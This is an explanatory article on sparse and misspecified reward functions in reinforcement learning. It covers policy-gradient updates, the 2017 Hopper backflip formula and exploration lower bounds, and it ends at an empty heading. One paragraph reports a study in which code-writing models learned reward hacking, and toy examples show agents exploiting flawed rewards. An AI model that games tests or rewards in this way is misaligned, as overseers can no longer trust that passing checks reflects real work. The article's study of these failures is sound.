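# Sparse and misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning: why hand-written reward functions can leave an agent searching at random

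## How a reward trains an agent that begins by acting at random

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by attempting it many times and receiving a number, the reward, for what it does. A training procedure adjusts the program so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more common, without anyone showing it the correct actions. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go and video games, control robots, and solve mathematical problems in ordinary written language.

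Often a person writes the rule for what earns a reward by hand, in a few lines of code. The rule may reward something other than what its designer wanted, or it may give no reward for anything the program does at the start, so the training procedure has nothing to learn from. Designers who try to fix one of these faults often cause the other.

### The training loop

The *agent* is the program being trained. In this example, it controls a robot in an empty room of ten squares by ten. The robot starts in the south-west corner, and its charging dock is in the north-east corner. At each step, the agent observes which square the robot is on and chooses one of four actions: a move north, south, east or west. (A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was.) The agent then receives a reward, which may be zero. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends after 18 moves, the fewest that can bring the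 robot to the dock, and the robot then goes back to its starting corner. The total reward is the sum of the rewards from one episode.

The *intended task* here is docking. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns numbers to the robot's behaviour, and it may not match that task.

Training changes the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and gives each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A new network has arbitrary settings, so its first choices have nothing to do with the task. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It begins by switching the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, and learns over many episodes to heat the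 room when it is cold. *Random exploration* means choosing actions with some randomness and no plan for what to try next. Agents that control robots or play games usually start this way, but Lambert points out that developers start language models from a network that has already learned a great deal from text.

### What one update does

Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family, change the policy in small steps. The agent plays a batch of episodes. For each action it took, the training procedure works out how to shift the network's settings so as to make that action more likely, and multiplies the shift by how much better than average the outcome was:

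Δθ ∝ (R − b) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's settings and Δθ is the change to them. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s, and ∇θ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the settings to raise that probability. R is the episode's total reward. The baseline b is, in the simplest version, the batch's average reward. Lambert traces this form to an older algorithm called REINFORCE and shows that the methods now used on language models elaborate on it.

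Suppose the robot earns one point for each square it has moved closer to the dock by the end of an episode, and it scores 2, 4, 5 and 9 points in four episodes. The average is 5, so the scores differ from it by −3, −1, 0 and +4. The update makes the actions in the 9-point episode more likely and those in the 2-point and 4-point episodes less likely. Some moves in the 9-point episode were unhelpful, and the update makes those more likely too. Over thousands of episodes, these errors mostly cancel out, because moves towards the dock occur more often in good episodes than in bad ones.

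Now suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for docking and 0 otherwise, and none of the four episodes ends on the dock. The average reward is 0, so every difference from it is 0 and the policy doesn't change, however close one of the attempts came. Giving every episode a reward of 5 would have the same result, because the average would also be 5. Without a baseline, that constant reward would produce nonzero updates, but Lambert gives an identity showing that they average to zero. The agent chooses its favourite actions more often, but each of those choices shifts the settings by less, so the shifts cancel on average and leave only noise.

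One success is enough for the agent to start learning. If the four episodes earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average reward is 0.25, and the update reinforces every action in the successful episode with a weight of 0.75, the amount by which that episode's reward exceeds the average.

### Two demands on a reward

A reward must therefore rank behaviours as the designer would, so that nothing the designer would reject earns more than something the designer would accept. A reward that gets this ranking wrong is *misspecified*. The reward must also distinguish between the attempts that the agent makes now. A reward that is zero, or constant, for almost everything the current agent does is *sparse*. Four invented rewards for the docking robot show that either fault can occur without the other.

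| Reward | Ranks behaviours as the designer would? | Distinguishes an untrained robot's attempts? | Best-paid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness: 18 minus the squares still to go at the end, counted east plus north | Yes | Yes | Docking |
| Docking: 1 if the robot ends on the dock, otherwise 0 | Yes | Hardly ever | Docking |
| Eastward: 1 each time the robot chooses to move east | No | Yes | Pushing against the east wall |
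| Mistyped dock: 1 if the robot ends on the square just west of the dock, otherwise 0 | No | Hardly ever | Stopping beside the dock |

Training with the eastward reward would appear to go well. Random episodes earn different amounts, so the updates can favor the moves that earn more, and the score climbs to 18. But a robot earns 18 by choosing east every time and spending half the episode against the wall, while a robot that docks can earn only 9. The docking reward doesn't have this flaw, but it is rarely earned by chance. There are about 69 billion sequences of 18 moves, and 48,620 of them end on the dock, so a robot that moves at random collects the reward about once in 1.4 million episodes.

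Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express the same distinction mathematically. They study the *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict which behaviour people prefer and replaces a hand-written reward. They call a reward model accurate to the extent that it ranks pairs of outputs in the same order as the true preferences do. Its reward variance measures how far apart it scores the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model can still score all of an agent's likely outputs almost alike. For a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and shrinks towards zero when the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so the agent learns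 as little from a task that is too easy as from one that is too hard.

A more informative reward also does not repair a faulty ranking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for models that learn to write code. One gives credit only if the program passes every test, and the other gives credit in proportion to the tests passed. Under both, the models learned *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without accomplishing the intended task. Hacking took hold slightly later with proportional credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the difference was negligible by the end of training. The update formula accounts for the small delay, since partial credit raises the average reward, so a hacked episode exceeds the average by less and is reinforced less strongly.

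### Sparse for which agent?

The opposite of a sparse reward is a *dense* one, which differs between an untrained agent's ordinary attempts and so gives information about which was better. The docking reward is a *pass/fail reward*, a common type that is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A pass/fail reward is sparse only for an agent that almost never passes, though people often treat "pass/fail" and "sparse" as synonyms. With the same reward function but a smaller room, three squares by three, and four moves allowed, the random robot docks about once in 43 episodes, which is often enough to learn from.

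Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, ran essentially this experiment on a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. After training on worked solutions, the model solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of the puzzles in FlowFree, a game in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that must not cross. After 1,000 steps of further training with a pass/fail reward, it solved 72.9% of mazes but still only 2.5% of FlowFree puzzles.

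Zhu and colleagues' training procedure compares 16 attempts at the same puzzle with one another, and a group of 16 failures produces no update. At a success rate of 2.4% on FlowFree, about a third of the groups would contain a success if all the puzzles were equally hard, so there must have been some signal, but evidently too little to improve the model. When the model instead received partial credit for things like leaving the dots in place and connecting them, its FlowFree success rate reached 7.9%. On mazes, partial credit brought the model to 72.2%, which was no better than with pass/fail rewards.

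Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, note that only a handful of the many papers on sparse rewards define the term. They formally define a reward as sparse if the share of possible steps from one situation to another that earn more than the usual reward is far below one. This measure ignores the agent, and they show that it predicts difficulty poorly. On a small map with 101 possible steps, 3 of them rewarded, they disabled up to four of the unrewarded steps. This slightly raised the share of rewarded steps, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

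In a second experiment, a team of agents had to cross laser beams on the way to an exit, and Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each crossing, given immediately or up to four steps later. The agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing, although the number of rewards stayed the same. Learning depends on whether the agent encounters rewards while doing what it already does, and whether they arrive soon enough after the actions that earned them.

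### Success by accident

Pass/fail rewards have another weakness, however often an agent receives them. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) calls a reward *underspecified* if it is the same for accidental success as for purposeful success. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that cannot see its maze has to follow the written instruction "Right Up Up Right", and it receives a reward of 1 if it ends at the goal. It receives the same reward if it goes up, right, right and up, or if it reaches the goal by a detour that begins with a step to the left. An agent that learns from these lucky routes learns the wrong meaning for the words, and the mistake will show when it is given a new maze.

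The other example is a program that must use a table of Olympic medals to answer which nation won the most silver. The correct answer is the United States, which also won the most gold, so a program that reads the gold column by mistake still earns full reward.

An underspecified reward never scores a failure above a success, so it is a less serious fault than rewarding an agent for pushing against a wall. But it does not determine which kind of success the agent learns, and the agent will usually first find the kind that is easier to reach by chance.

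### Why the choice is awkward

A reward that matches the task exactly is often short and easy to write, such as 1 for a win in chess or 1 for docking in the robot's case. It tends to be sparse because the agent receives it only for finishing the task, which a beginner rarely does. Random exploration then amounts to *brute-force search*, in which the agent tries action sequences without learning which failed ones came closer to success. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, separates the problem of finding a rewarded sequence from the problem of learning to repeat it in slightly different situations. Random exploration solves the first problem only where random actions have a reasonable probability of reaching a reward.

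To guide the agent before it can finish the task, the designer has to reward something else, usually a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that tends to go along with success. Nearness to the dock is a good proxy in an empty room. It becomes a bad one when a wall crosses the room, with a gap at the far end, and the robot has enough moves to go around. A robot pressed against the wall one square short of the dock then earns 17, while one that has gone most of the way to the gap may earn 10, although the designer would much prefer the second position. The same reward function is now misspecified because the room changed.

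*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a range of possible rewards, from those that are easy to optimise but fit the designer's intention poorly to those that fit it well but can be too sparse to learn from. The completion flag in robotics, which gives the agent a 1 for a finished job, is an example of the second kind. Designers mostly find a reward between these extremes by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and revise the reward. How hard this is depends a good deal on the task. *AI Safety 101* illustrates the difficulty with a reward for making a simulated robot do a backflip.

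## The backflip written as a formula

The backflip in *AI Safety 101* comes from a joint project of two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, announced in June 2017. Their researchers trained agents by asking people which of two short video clips looked better, instead of writing a reward by hand. One demonstration was a simulated robot doing backflips. OpenAI's researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand and printed the code in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

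### A robot with one leg

The robot, called Hopper, is a standard test problem for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the manual page for the current version, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. It can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each step, the agent observes 11 numbers that describe the robot's height, the angles of its joints and how fast its parts are moving. It then chooses a torque, or turning force, for each hinge, on a scale from −1 to 1. There are 125 steps a second, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

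Hopper's designers meant it to hop forwards. Its usual reward gives the agent a point for every timestep the robot is upright, adds more for forward speed and subtracts a little for large torques. The episode normally ends as soon as the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). A backflip takes the torso through 360 degrees, so a designer who wants one must first switch this rule off.

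When an episode ends can matter as much as the reward. The project's research paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), explains that ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task, even if the agent never sees a reward function. The researchers therefore removed these endings from their robot tasks. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares the usual Hopper with a DeepMind version in which the episode continues after a fall and the fallen robot keeps earning 0, which makes the reward sparser in practice.

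### The formula, term by term

OpenAI's code calculates this reward at every step:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The code takes each quantity from the agent's observations by number, and Gymnasium's manual lists what the numbers mean.

*Backroll* is observation 7, the angular velocity of the torso, with its sign reversed so that turning backwards counts as positive. The unit is radians per second, and a full turn is about 6.28 radians. The software limits velocities to between -10 and 10, so the robot gains nothing by spinning faster.

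*Height* is observation 0, the height of the torso in metres. It is about 1.25 when the robot starts.

*Vel_act* multiplies the agent's action at each of the three hinges, a torque, by that hinge's angular velocity (observations 8, 9 and 10) and adds up the results. Torque times angular velocity is power, so this term measures how hard the motors are driving the joints in the direction they are already moving. It is positive when the leg straightens to push off and negative when the motors act as brakes.

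*Backslide* is observation 5, the horizontal velocity of the torso, again with its sign reversed. It is positive when the robot travels backwards.

Suppose the robot is in the air with a backroll of 5, a height of 1.5, a vel_act of 2 and a backslide of 1. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.7, and the reward for that step is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5. A robot that stands still has a backroll of 0 and gets a reward of 0, since backroll multiplies everything else. The table gives the rewards for this and other invented moments.

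| Moment | backroll | height | vel_act | backslide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping straight up | 0 | 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning backwards in the air | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Turning forwards in the air | −5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −8 |
| Toppling onto its back | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Turning forwards while the motors brake hard | −5 | 1.25 | −20 | 0 | 3.1 |

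The weights are a misleading guide to which terms matter. Height has the largest weight, but rising 25 centimetres adds only 0.075 to the bracket. Vel_act ranges from −30 to 30, so it can add or subtract up to 3. That range explains the odd last row of the table, where hard braking makes the bracket negative and multiplying it by a negative backroll gives a positive reward for turning the wrong way. This is an error in the formula, but probably a harmless one, because braking slows the joints and so can't last long.

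Angular velocity multiplied by time is an angle, and each step lasts 0.008 seconds. If the bracket stayed at 1, the rewards from a whole episode would therefore add up to the robot's net backward rotation, in radians, divided by 0.008. One full backward turn would earn about 785 points, while rocking back and then forward again would earn roughly zero.

### What the formula leaves out

A person who asks for a backflip expects the robot to jump, turn over once in the air and land on its foot. But OpenAI's formula doesn't use observation 1, the angle of the torso, so the reward is the same whether the robot is upright or upside down. It also has no term for whether the foot is on the ground, and a robot that rolled backwards along the floor would earn a positive reward. It gives no bonus for finishing the turn or for landing.

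The formula still rewards a good landing indirectly. Eight seconds is long enough for several flips, and a robot that lands on its foot can jump again and earn about 785 more points, while one that lands on its head has difficulty rotating any further. The landing therefore matters for every flip except the last one in an episode. This may be why such a short formula works at all.

Other designers have made the reward depend on landing. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022), a four-legged robot earns 5 points for every radian it turns in the air, but receives them only when it lands. This is closer to what people mean by a backflip, but the reward arrives later, after the actions that earned it.

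A formula that uses only the current moment also makes it hard to specify a number of turns. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained Hopper to do a double backflip on each jump, using 300 human judgements and a reward model that took earlier moments into account. With a reward model that scored each moment separately, the robot failed to learn the trick. A hand-written reward for a double backflip would need some record of how far the robot had turned since take-off.

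### Two hours of work

OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing their reward function, and the robot learned to backflip with it. They judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip they got from human comparisons, which had taken an evaluator less than an hour. That judgment is their own opinion of two animations, one for each method, and they gave no score for either robot.

The research paper makes a stronger claim, listing the backflip among several new behaviours for which "it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function". That is hard to reconcile with the footnote, at least for the backflip, since some of the same people had engineered one in an afternoon. The announcement's description of the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify" fits the evidence better. A person can compare two clips knowing only what a backflip looks like. Writing the formula required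 knowing what each observation measured, choosing three weights and thinking of rewarding motor power, which few people would associate with a backflip.

Many readers will never have seen the formula. The paper leaves it out, and so does *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work. The announcement describes the robot learning the backflip from about 900 pieces of human feedback, without a goal specified in advance.

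### If only a finished backflip counted

A designer could avoid the formula's omissions with a pass/fail reward. The robot would earn 1 if it left the ground, turned backwards through a full circle and landed on its foot without falling over, and 0 otherwise. This reward matches the request much more closely than the formula does, since rolling along the floor or crash-landing would earn nothing.

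An untrained robot would almost certainly learn nothing from this formula. Its three torques change at random 125 times a second, so a push one way is soon countered by a push the other way. The leg twitches, the torso leans, and the robot falls and keeps twitching until the eight seconds are up.

To do a backflip, the robot has to bend its leg, lean back, straighten the leg hard, fold up in the air and unfold in time to land. If this takes a second, the robot has to choose a set of three torques about 125 times, and most of these choices have to suit the ones before. Random choices are very unlikely to produce such a sequence even once.

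Every episode in the batch therefore earns 0, and the policy doesn't change, as when the docking robot never reached its dock. The next batch is just as unlikely to earn a reward. In one episode, the robot may leave the ground and turn a third of the way round before it crashes. A human coach would be pleased with that attempt, but it also earns 0, so the robot is no more likely to repeat it.

Many training methods add a small bonus, called an entropy bonus, for keeping the agent's actions varied. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used one when they trained their robots on learned rewards. If the agent never received any other reward, this bonus would gradually make its flailing more random.

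This is a thought experiment. OpenAI and DeepMind reported no run in which Hopper had a pass/fail reward for a backflip. In the closest published experiments, the agent also received its reward only at the end of the episode, but the reward was a graded score rather than a pass or fail.

Vezzi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds*, taught a simulated four-legged robot to backflip by scoring it at the end of each episode. The score depended on the greatest height the robot had reached and how far it had tipped over, plus a bonus if the episode had ended successfully. They chose this reward partly because they thought that rewarding the robot throughout the episode might lead to unwanted behaviour. They call the reward sparse, but half a flip scored higher than a quarter flip, so the robot could still learn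 from failed attempts.

They also made the search easier. Their robot held a fixed pose in the air and while landing, so the first stage of training only had to find a good take-off. That stage used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the whole policy and moves it towards the versions that score best. A second stage refined the motion with a dense reward. Even so, the robot could hardly manage a backflip without springs added to its joints.

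A graded score at the end of an episode is not always enough for an agent to learn a task. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) tried to train a simulated human body, moved by muscles, to jump from a standing start and reach as high as possible. When the only reward was the maximum height, given at the end of the episode, training didn't find a good solution. The paper attributes this to the large number of muscles the agent had to control at once. With a denser reward, the simulated jumper learned to swing its arms and reached about 2.85 metres. A pass/fail reward for a backflip would give an agent less information than either of these rewards, so the robot would very likely flail, though nobody has measured for how long.

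### What the backflip is evidence of

People often tell the backflip story as if hand-writing the reward had been hopeless. *DIY RLHF*, a tutorial from the consultancy AE Studio, says in its main text that designing a reward for this behaviour "may have been extremely difficult or impossible". *AI Safety 101* suggests that an agent learning backflips purely by trial and error, with nobody to watch, might be highly inefficient, although it is discussing an agent that must cope with many different bodies and places. Such accounts can easily give the impression that a robot flails at random because a person wrote its reward by hand.

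OpenAI's hand-written reward was dense, so its robot was never in that position. The same untrained robot twitches until it falls over. If it falls on its back, it has turned backwards through about a quarter of a circle, which earns roughly 200 points before the bonuses in the bracket, and if it falls on its face, it loses about as much. Rewards therefore differ widely in the first batch of episodes, and the updates favour whatever the robot did before it fell backwards. From there it can earn more by falling faster, then by pushing off as it falls, and eventually by going all the way round.

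*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) offers some independent evidence. It compares OpenAI's backflip formula with several rewards for running, based on the behaviour of a Hopper that chose its actions at random. One of its measures correlates the total rewards from whole episodes, which would be impossible if every random episode earned the same total. By that measure, rewards for flipping and running in the same direction were more alike than rewards for flipping and running in opposite directions. This would be expected if much of the difference between random episodes comes from which way the robot falls, since a robot that topples backwards both turns and travels backwards.

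The 2017 example shows that a backflip is hard to specify. Two hours of expert work produced a formula that omits the landing and, in rare moments, rewards the robot for turning the wrong way, and the resulting flip was clumsy. The designers were right to reward something that even a falling robot does to some degree. The example cannot show how badly a sparse reward fails, because nobody involved used one.

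They may also have been lucky in what they chose to measure. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a different one-legged robot to do a front flip, and tried rewarding the angular velocity of its thigh, the uppermost part of its body. This is close to what backroll measures on Hopper. The robot learned to bend and straighten its knee quickly without ever leaving the ground. Its thigh reached 8.7 radians per second while its calf turned the other way.

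They next tried rewarding the whole body's angular momentum. The robot now jumped, but it kept its leg stretched out and turned too slowly to complete the flip. The reward that worked was the whole body's rotation rate, which is its angular momentum divided by its moment of inertia, a measure of how strongly a body resists being spun. The robot learned to raise this rate by folding its knee in the air, as a diver tucks to spin faster. It sped up from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second and completed the flip.

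The timing of the reward, which has little to do with anyone's idea of a flip, may explain why rewarding one body part's rotation failed here and succeeded on Hopper. Kang and colleagues applied the reward only during the 0.55 seconds allotted to the flight, so the robot could fold its leg beforehand without losing any reward and then swing its thigh forward to gain some. OpenAI's formula applies at every step, so Hopper loses most of the reward it gets for swinging its torso backwards when the torso swings forwards again.

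Backflips have remained sensitive to the choice of reward in robots with more limbs. *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) tests a method that supports a humanoid robot with an external force while it practises. Most of its comparisons use the same rewards with and without the support. For the backflip, the researchers also trained an unsupported robot with rewards they had retuned by hand, because they thought the task was too sensitive to the reward for the comparison to be fair otherwise.

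## A corridor with one rewarded path: what blind search costs

Nobody knows what share of Hopper's possible movements would count as a backflip, so nobody can calculate how long it would take to do one by moving at random. Theorists study simpler tasks, in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, because they can count the possible sequences.

In one version, a robot starts in a room with four doors. Behind each door is another room with four doors, and the episode ends after the robot has gone through 20 doors. One route leads to a reward of 1, and all the others lead to 0. The rooms on the right route form a corridor, but nothing marks them. The robot gets 0 whether it goes wrong at the first door or the last.

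The corridor has 4^20 routes, or about 1.1 trillion. A robot that opens doors at random needs an average of 1.1 trillion episodes to find the reward, which takes about 35 years at 1,000 episodes a second. Each extra door multiplies that time by four, so a corridor of 25 doors would take about 36,000 years. A computer 1,000 times faster would still need about 36 years.

Now suppose a light comes on whenever the robot goes through a correct door. The robot can try the doors of the first room one by one until it sees the light, then do the same in the second room, and so on. It needs at most four trials for each of the 20 choices, or 80 episodes in all, which take less than a tenth of a second.

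The signal can be delayed. If the robot learns at the end of each episode how many doors it got right before its first mistake, 80 episodes are still enough, because it can change one choice and see whether the number goes up. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analyse all three reward schemes in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. By their measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, only the single reward makes a long corridor much harder than a short one.

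### Why a cleverer algorithm does not help

A robot that opens doors at random wastes some time by repeating routes. With a perfect memory, it could try the routes in random order without repeating any. It would then have an even chance of finding the reward within about 550 billion episodes, a little over a quarter fewer than the 760 billion the random robot needs.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be sure of doing better than the list. They count the time steps, meaning individual actions, that an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Their theorem is about tasks in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If the agent has A actions to choose from and an episode lasts T steps, then:

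- crossing off a list solves any such task within T × A^T / 2 time steps
- for every algorithm, there is some task that takes it at least T × (A^T / 2 − 1) time steps.

(A^T / 2 is rounded up when it isn't a whole number.) For 4 doors and 20 steps, both limits come to about 11 trillion time steps, or 17 years at 1,000 episodes a second.

The proof of the second limit uses a large set of buildings, one for each possible route. The buildings are identical except that each has its reward at the end of a different route. The same algorithm runs in all of them. In the first episode it has no information, so it opens the same doors in every building. (If it makes random choices, the proof fixes one set of random numbers and uses it in every building.) This route leads to the reward in only one building. In the others, the algorithm's observations have been identical, so it again opens the same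 doors in the second episode and finds the reward in at most one of them.

After n episodes, the algorithm has found the reward in at most n buildings. In all the others it must choose the same policy, which can be right in only one of them. It therefore ends with the right policy in at most n + 1 buildings. For an even chance in each building, n + 1 must be at least half the total number of buildings.

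With two doors and three steps, for example, there are eight buildings. After three episodes the algorithm has found the reward in up to three of them, and a guess will be right in one of the other five. It can therefore succeed in four of the eight, so three episodes are just enough.

Learning becomes brute-force search here because a failed attempt rules out one route and gives no information about any other. The best an algorithm can do is avoid repeating routes. This limit applies to neural networks and to any method of exploring. But it describes the worst task for each algorithm, and an algorithm that happens to try the right route first will solve its building at once. The limit also assumes that every route leads to a separate room, so nothing the robot learns in one room helps in another.

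### A chain that defeats policy gradients

Many agents can recognise when they have got further than before. Suppose the robot moves along a chain of 20 squares. On each square, one of the four actions takes it to the next square and the other three end the episode. Only one sequence of 20 actions earns the reward, so a robot that moves at random still needs 1.1 trillion episodes on average to find it. But failed attempts now provide useful information, since a robot that reaches square 7 has found six correct actions.

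An algorithm can use this information by recording which actions it has tried on which squares and assuming that anything untried might lead to a large reward. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a limit of S × A × T time steps for one such algorithm, R-MAX, where S is the number of different situations. For the chain, the limit is 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 time steps, or 80 episodes. In the building with separate rooms, S is about 366 billion, so keeping records doesn't help.

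Most agents instead explore by adding some randomness to each action, which researchers call dithering. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses a chain to show that dithering can take exponentially many episodes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives two reasons: a dithering agent keeps returning to actions it already knows are bad, and it doesn't plan ahead to reach a distant square where it could learn something new.

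Policy-gradient methods usually rely on this kind of randomness. When every episode in a batch earns 0, the update is 0. On a long chain, even an infinitely large batch would help little, as Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. It would give the exact gradient, which is the direction that raises the average reward fastest and the steepness of that rise, but the steepness is almost zero.

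A short calculation shows why. If p₁ is the robot's probability of choosing the right action on the first square, p₂ on the second, and so on, its chance of earning the reward is

J = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

The slope of J with respect to p₁ is the product of the other 19 probabilities. If each is 1/4, the slope is (1/4)^19, or about 0.0000000000036. Raising p₁ therefore barely increases J while the other 19 actions are still random, and the same is true of improving any other single action.

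Some optimisation methods also use second or higher derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes, but these are tiny too. The second derivative with respect to p₁ and p₂ is the product of the remaining 18 probabilities, which is only four times as large as the slope. Each further derivative removes one more factor of 1/4, so a derivative is sizeable only if it involves nearly all the actions.

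Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on a chain of H + 2 squares with four actions, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for any policy that chooses the right action less than a quarter of the time on every square. The same limit applies to higher derivatives up to an order of roughly H / log H. When H is 1,000, the limit is about 10^−119, which rounds to 0 in the single-precision numbers often used to train neural networks. The constants in the proof are loose, and it covers the gradient only when H is above about 560. The 20-square calculation shows that the gradient becomes useless on much shorter chains.

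A gradient close to zero is normally a sign that training has finished, because the gradient is zero at a maximum. Here the gradient is close to zero even though the policy is very bad. Its score is at least about (H + 1)/8 below the best possible score, and no policy can score above H + 1. A training procedure that stops when the gradient is small would stop before learning anything.

*Natural* policy gradients are an exception in theory. They rescale each update to cancel out how rarely the agent visits a square. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method makes steady progress with exact gradients. For H = 1,000, their formula gives about two million updates to come within one point of the best score. But calculating exact gradients requires knowing what lies beyond squares the agent has never reached. An agent that has earned only zeros would estimate the gradient as 0, which would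 still be 0 after rescaling.

Other proofs that policy gradients find the best policy avoid the problem by changing where episodes begin. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, assume a simulator that can start the agent in any important situation, and acknowledge that random exploration alone may not be enough. If the robot sometimes started on the last square of the chain, it would earn the reward in a quarter of those episodes and quickly learn the final action. It could then learn the action before that, and so on back to the start. This works well if the designer can put the robot wherever it needs to start, which is easier in a simulator than in a real building.

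### Drifting across flat ground

In practice, an agent has to estimate the gradient from a limited batch of episodes, and its estimates contain random error. Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, argue that this error can turn training into a random walk. Their argument treats the network's settings as a position on a landscape whose height is the average reward. Training tries to climb:

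new settings = old settings + step size × (gradient + noise)

On a slope, the noise largely cancels out over many updates, while the gradient consistently moves the settings uphill. With a sparse reward, most of the landscape is flat and the gradient there is practically zero. Only the noise moves the settings, so they drift with no tendency to move towards the reward.

A random walk in three or more dimensions may never reach its target. Suppose the useful region, where the landscape begins to slope, is a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R from the starting point. If the network has d settings, the chance of ever reaching the ball is

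(r / R)^(d − 2)

If R is twice r, the chance is 1/2 with 3 settings, 1/256 with 10, and about 1 in 3 × 10^29 with 100. Policy networks usually have thousands of settings or more.

These figures don't apply directly to real networks. The formula assumes equally strong noise in all directions and a single, ball-shaped useful region. Many different settings of a neural network can produce the same behaviour, so the useful regions may be much larger and more numerous. The formula does show that a longer training run doesn't guarantee success.

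Morere and colleagues illustrate the drift with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They trained a policy with two settings on a sparse-reward version five times, for 1,000 updates each. Runs that started in the flat area of the reward landscape wandered over it, while those that started on a slope of that landscape converged on a solution. With two settings, the formula gives a probability of 1, so a true random walk would eventually succeed. The example is therefore evidence that the search is slow, but the risk that it never ends arises only with more settings.

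This drift is different from the randomness of the agent's actions. A policy that opens each door with probability 1/4 makes new random choices in every episode, even if training never changes it. In a random walk, the probabilities change between episodes, and the changes accumulate. The robot might come to strongly prefer the third door, although that door has never earned it any reward. It would then repeat much the same route and explore less than an untrained robot.

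Random changes to an agent's settings can also help. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) tests agents with random noise added to their settings, which makes them behave differently but consistently. On sparse versions of Mountain Car and a pole-swinging task, only these agents learned successful policies. Agents with noise added to their actions never found a reward. A car that keeps to one slightly altered policy may rock rhythmically, which is unlikely if it makes a new random choice at each step. On a third task, with a simulated running animal, the agents found some reward but never learned to run successfully.

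The random-walk account also assumes that updates stay noisy where the reward is flat. In the simplest method they don't, because a batch of zero rewards leaves the settings unchanged. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) demonstrates this with an agent that chooses among three actions, only one of which is rewarded. When the agent started with a strong preference for a wrong action and the rewards had no noise, none of the training methods changed its behaviour. With random noise added to the rewards, the paper's new methods could drift away from the bad preference and learn.

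Noise often comes from prediction errors too. Many training procedures subtract a second neural network's prediction of the reward instead of the batch's average. The prediction is never exactly right, so even a batch of zero rewards produces small differences. Some procedures then divide these differences by their typical size to keep the updates equally strong, which magnifies meaningless errors when there is no reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) warns that this can halt exploration. Its own method scales down large rewards but leaves small ones unchanged.

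Gradient noise is also large in ordinary training. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (2025) reports measurements from 2020 in which gradients estimated from about 1,000 samples were nearly at right angles to the true gradient, and matching its direction took over a million samples. Agents still learn despite this noise because a slight tendency in the right direction adds up over many updates, but there is no such tendency where the reward landscape is flat.

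Real tasks with sparse rewards can be flat in this way, but not all are. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plots how the reward changes as a network's settings move along the estimated gradient. The reward tended to rise in easy tasks with dense rewards, but in tasks with sparse rewards it often stayed flat, and in some it swung widely. However, the plot for Freeway, a road-crossing video game with sparse rewards, looked much like those for games with dense rewards, and the agent found a nearly optimal policy.

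### What the argument assumes

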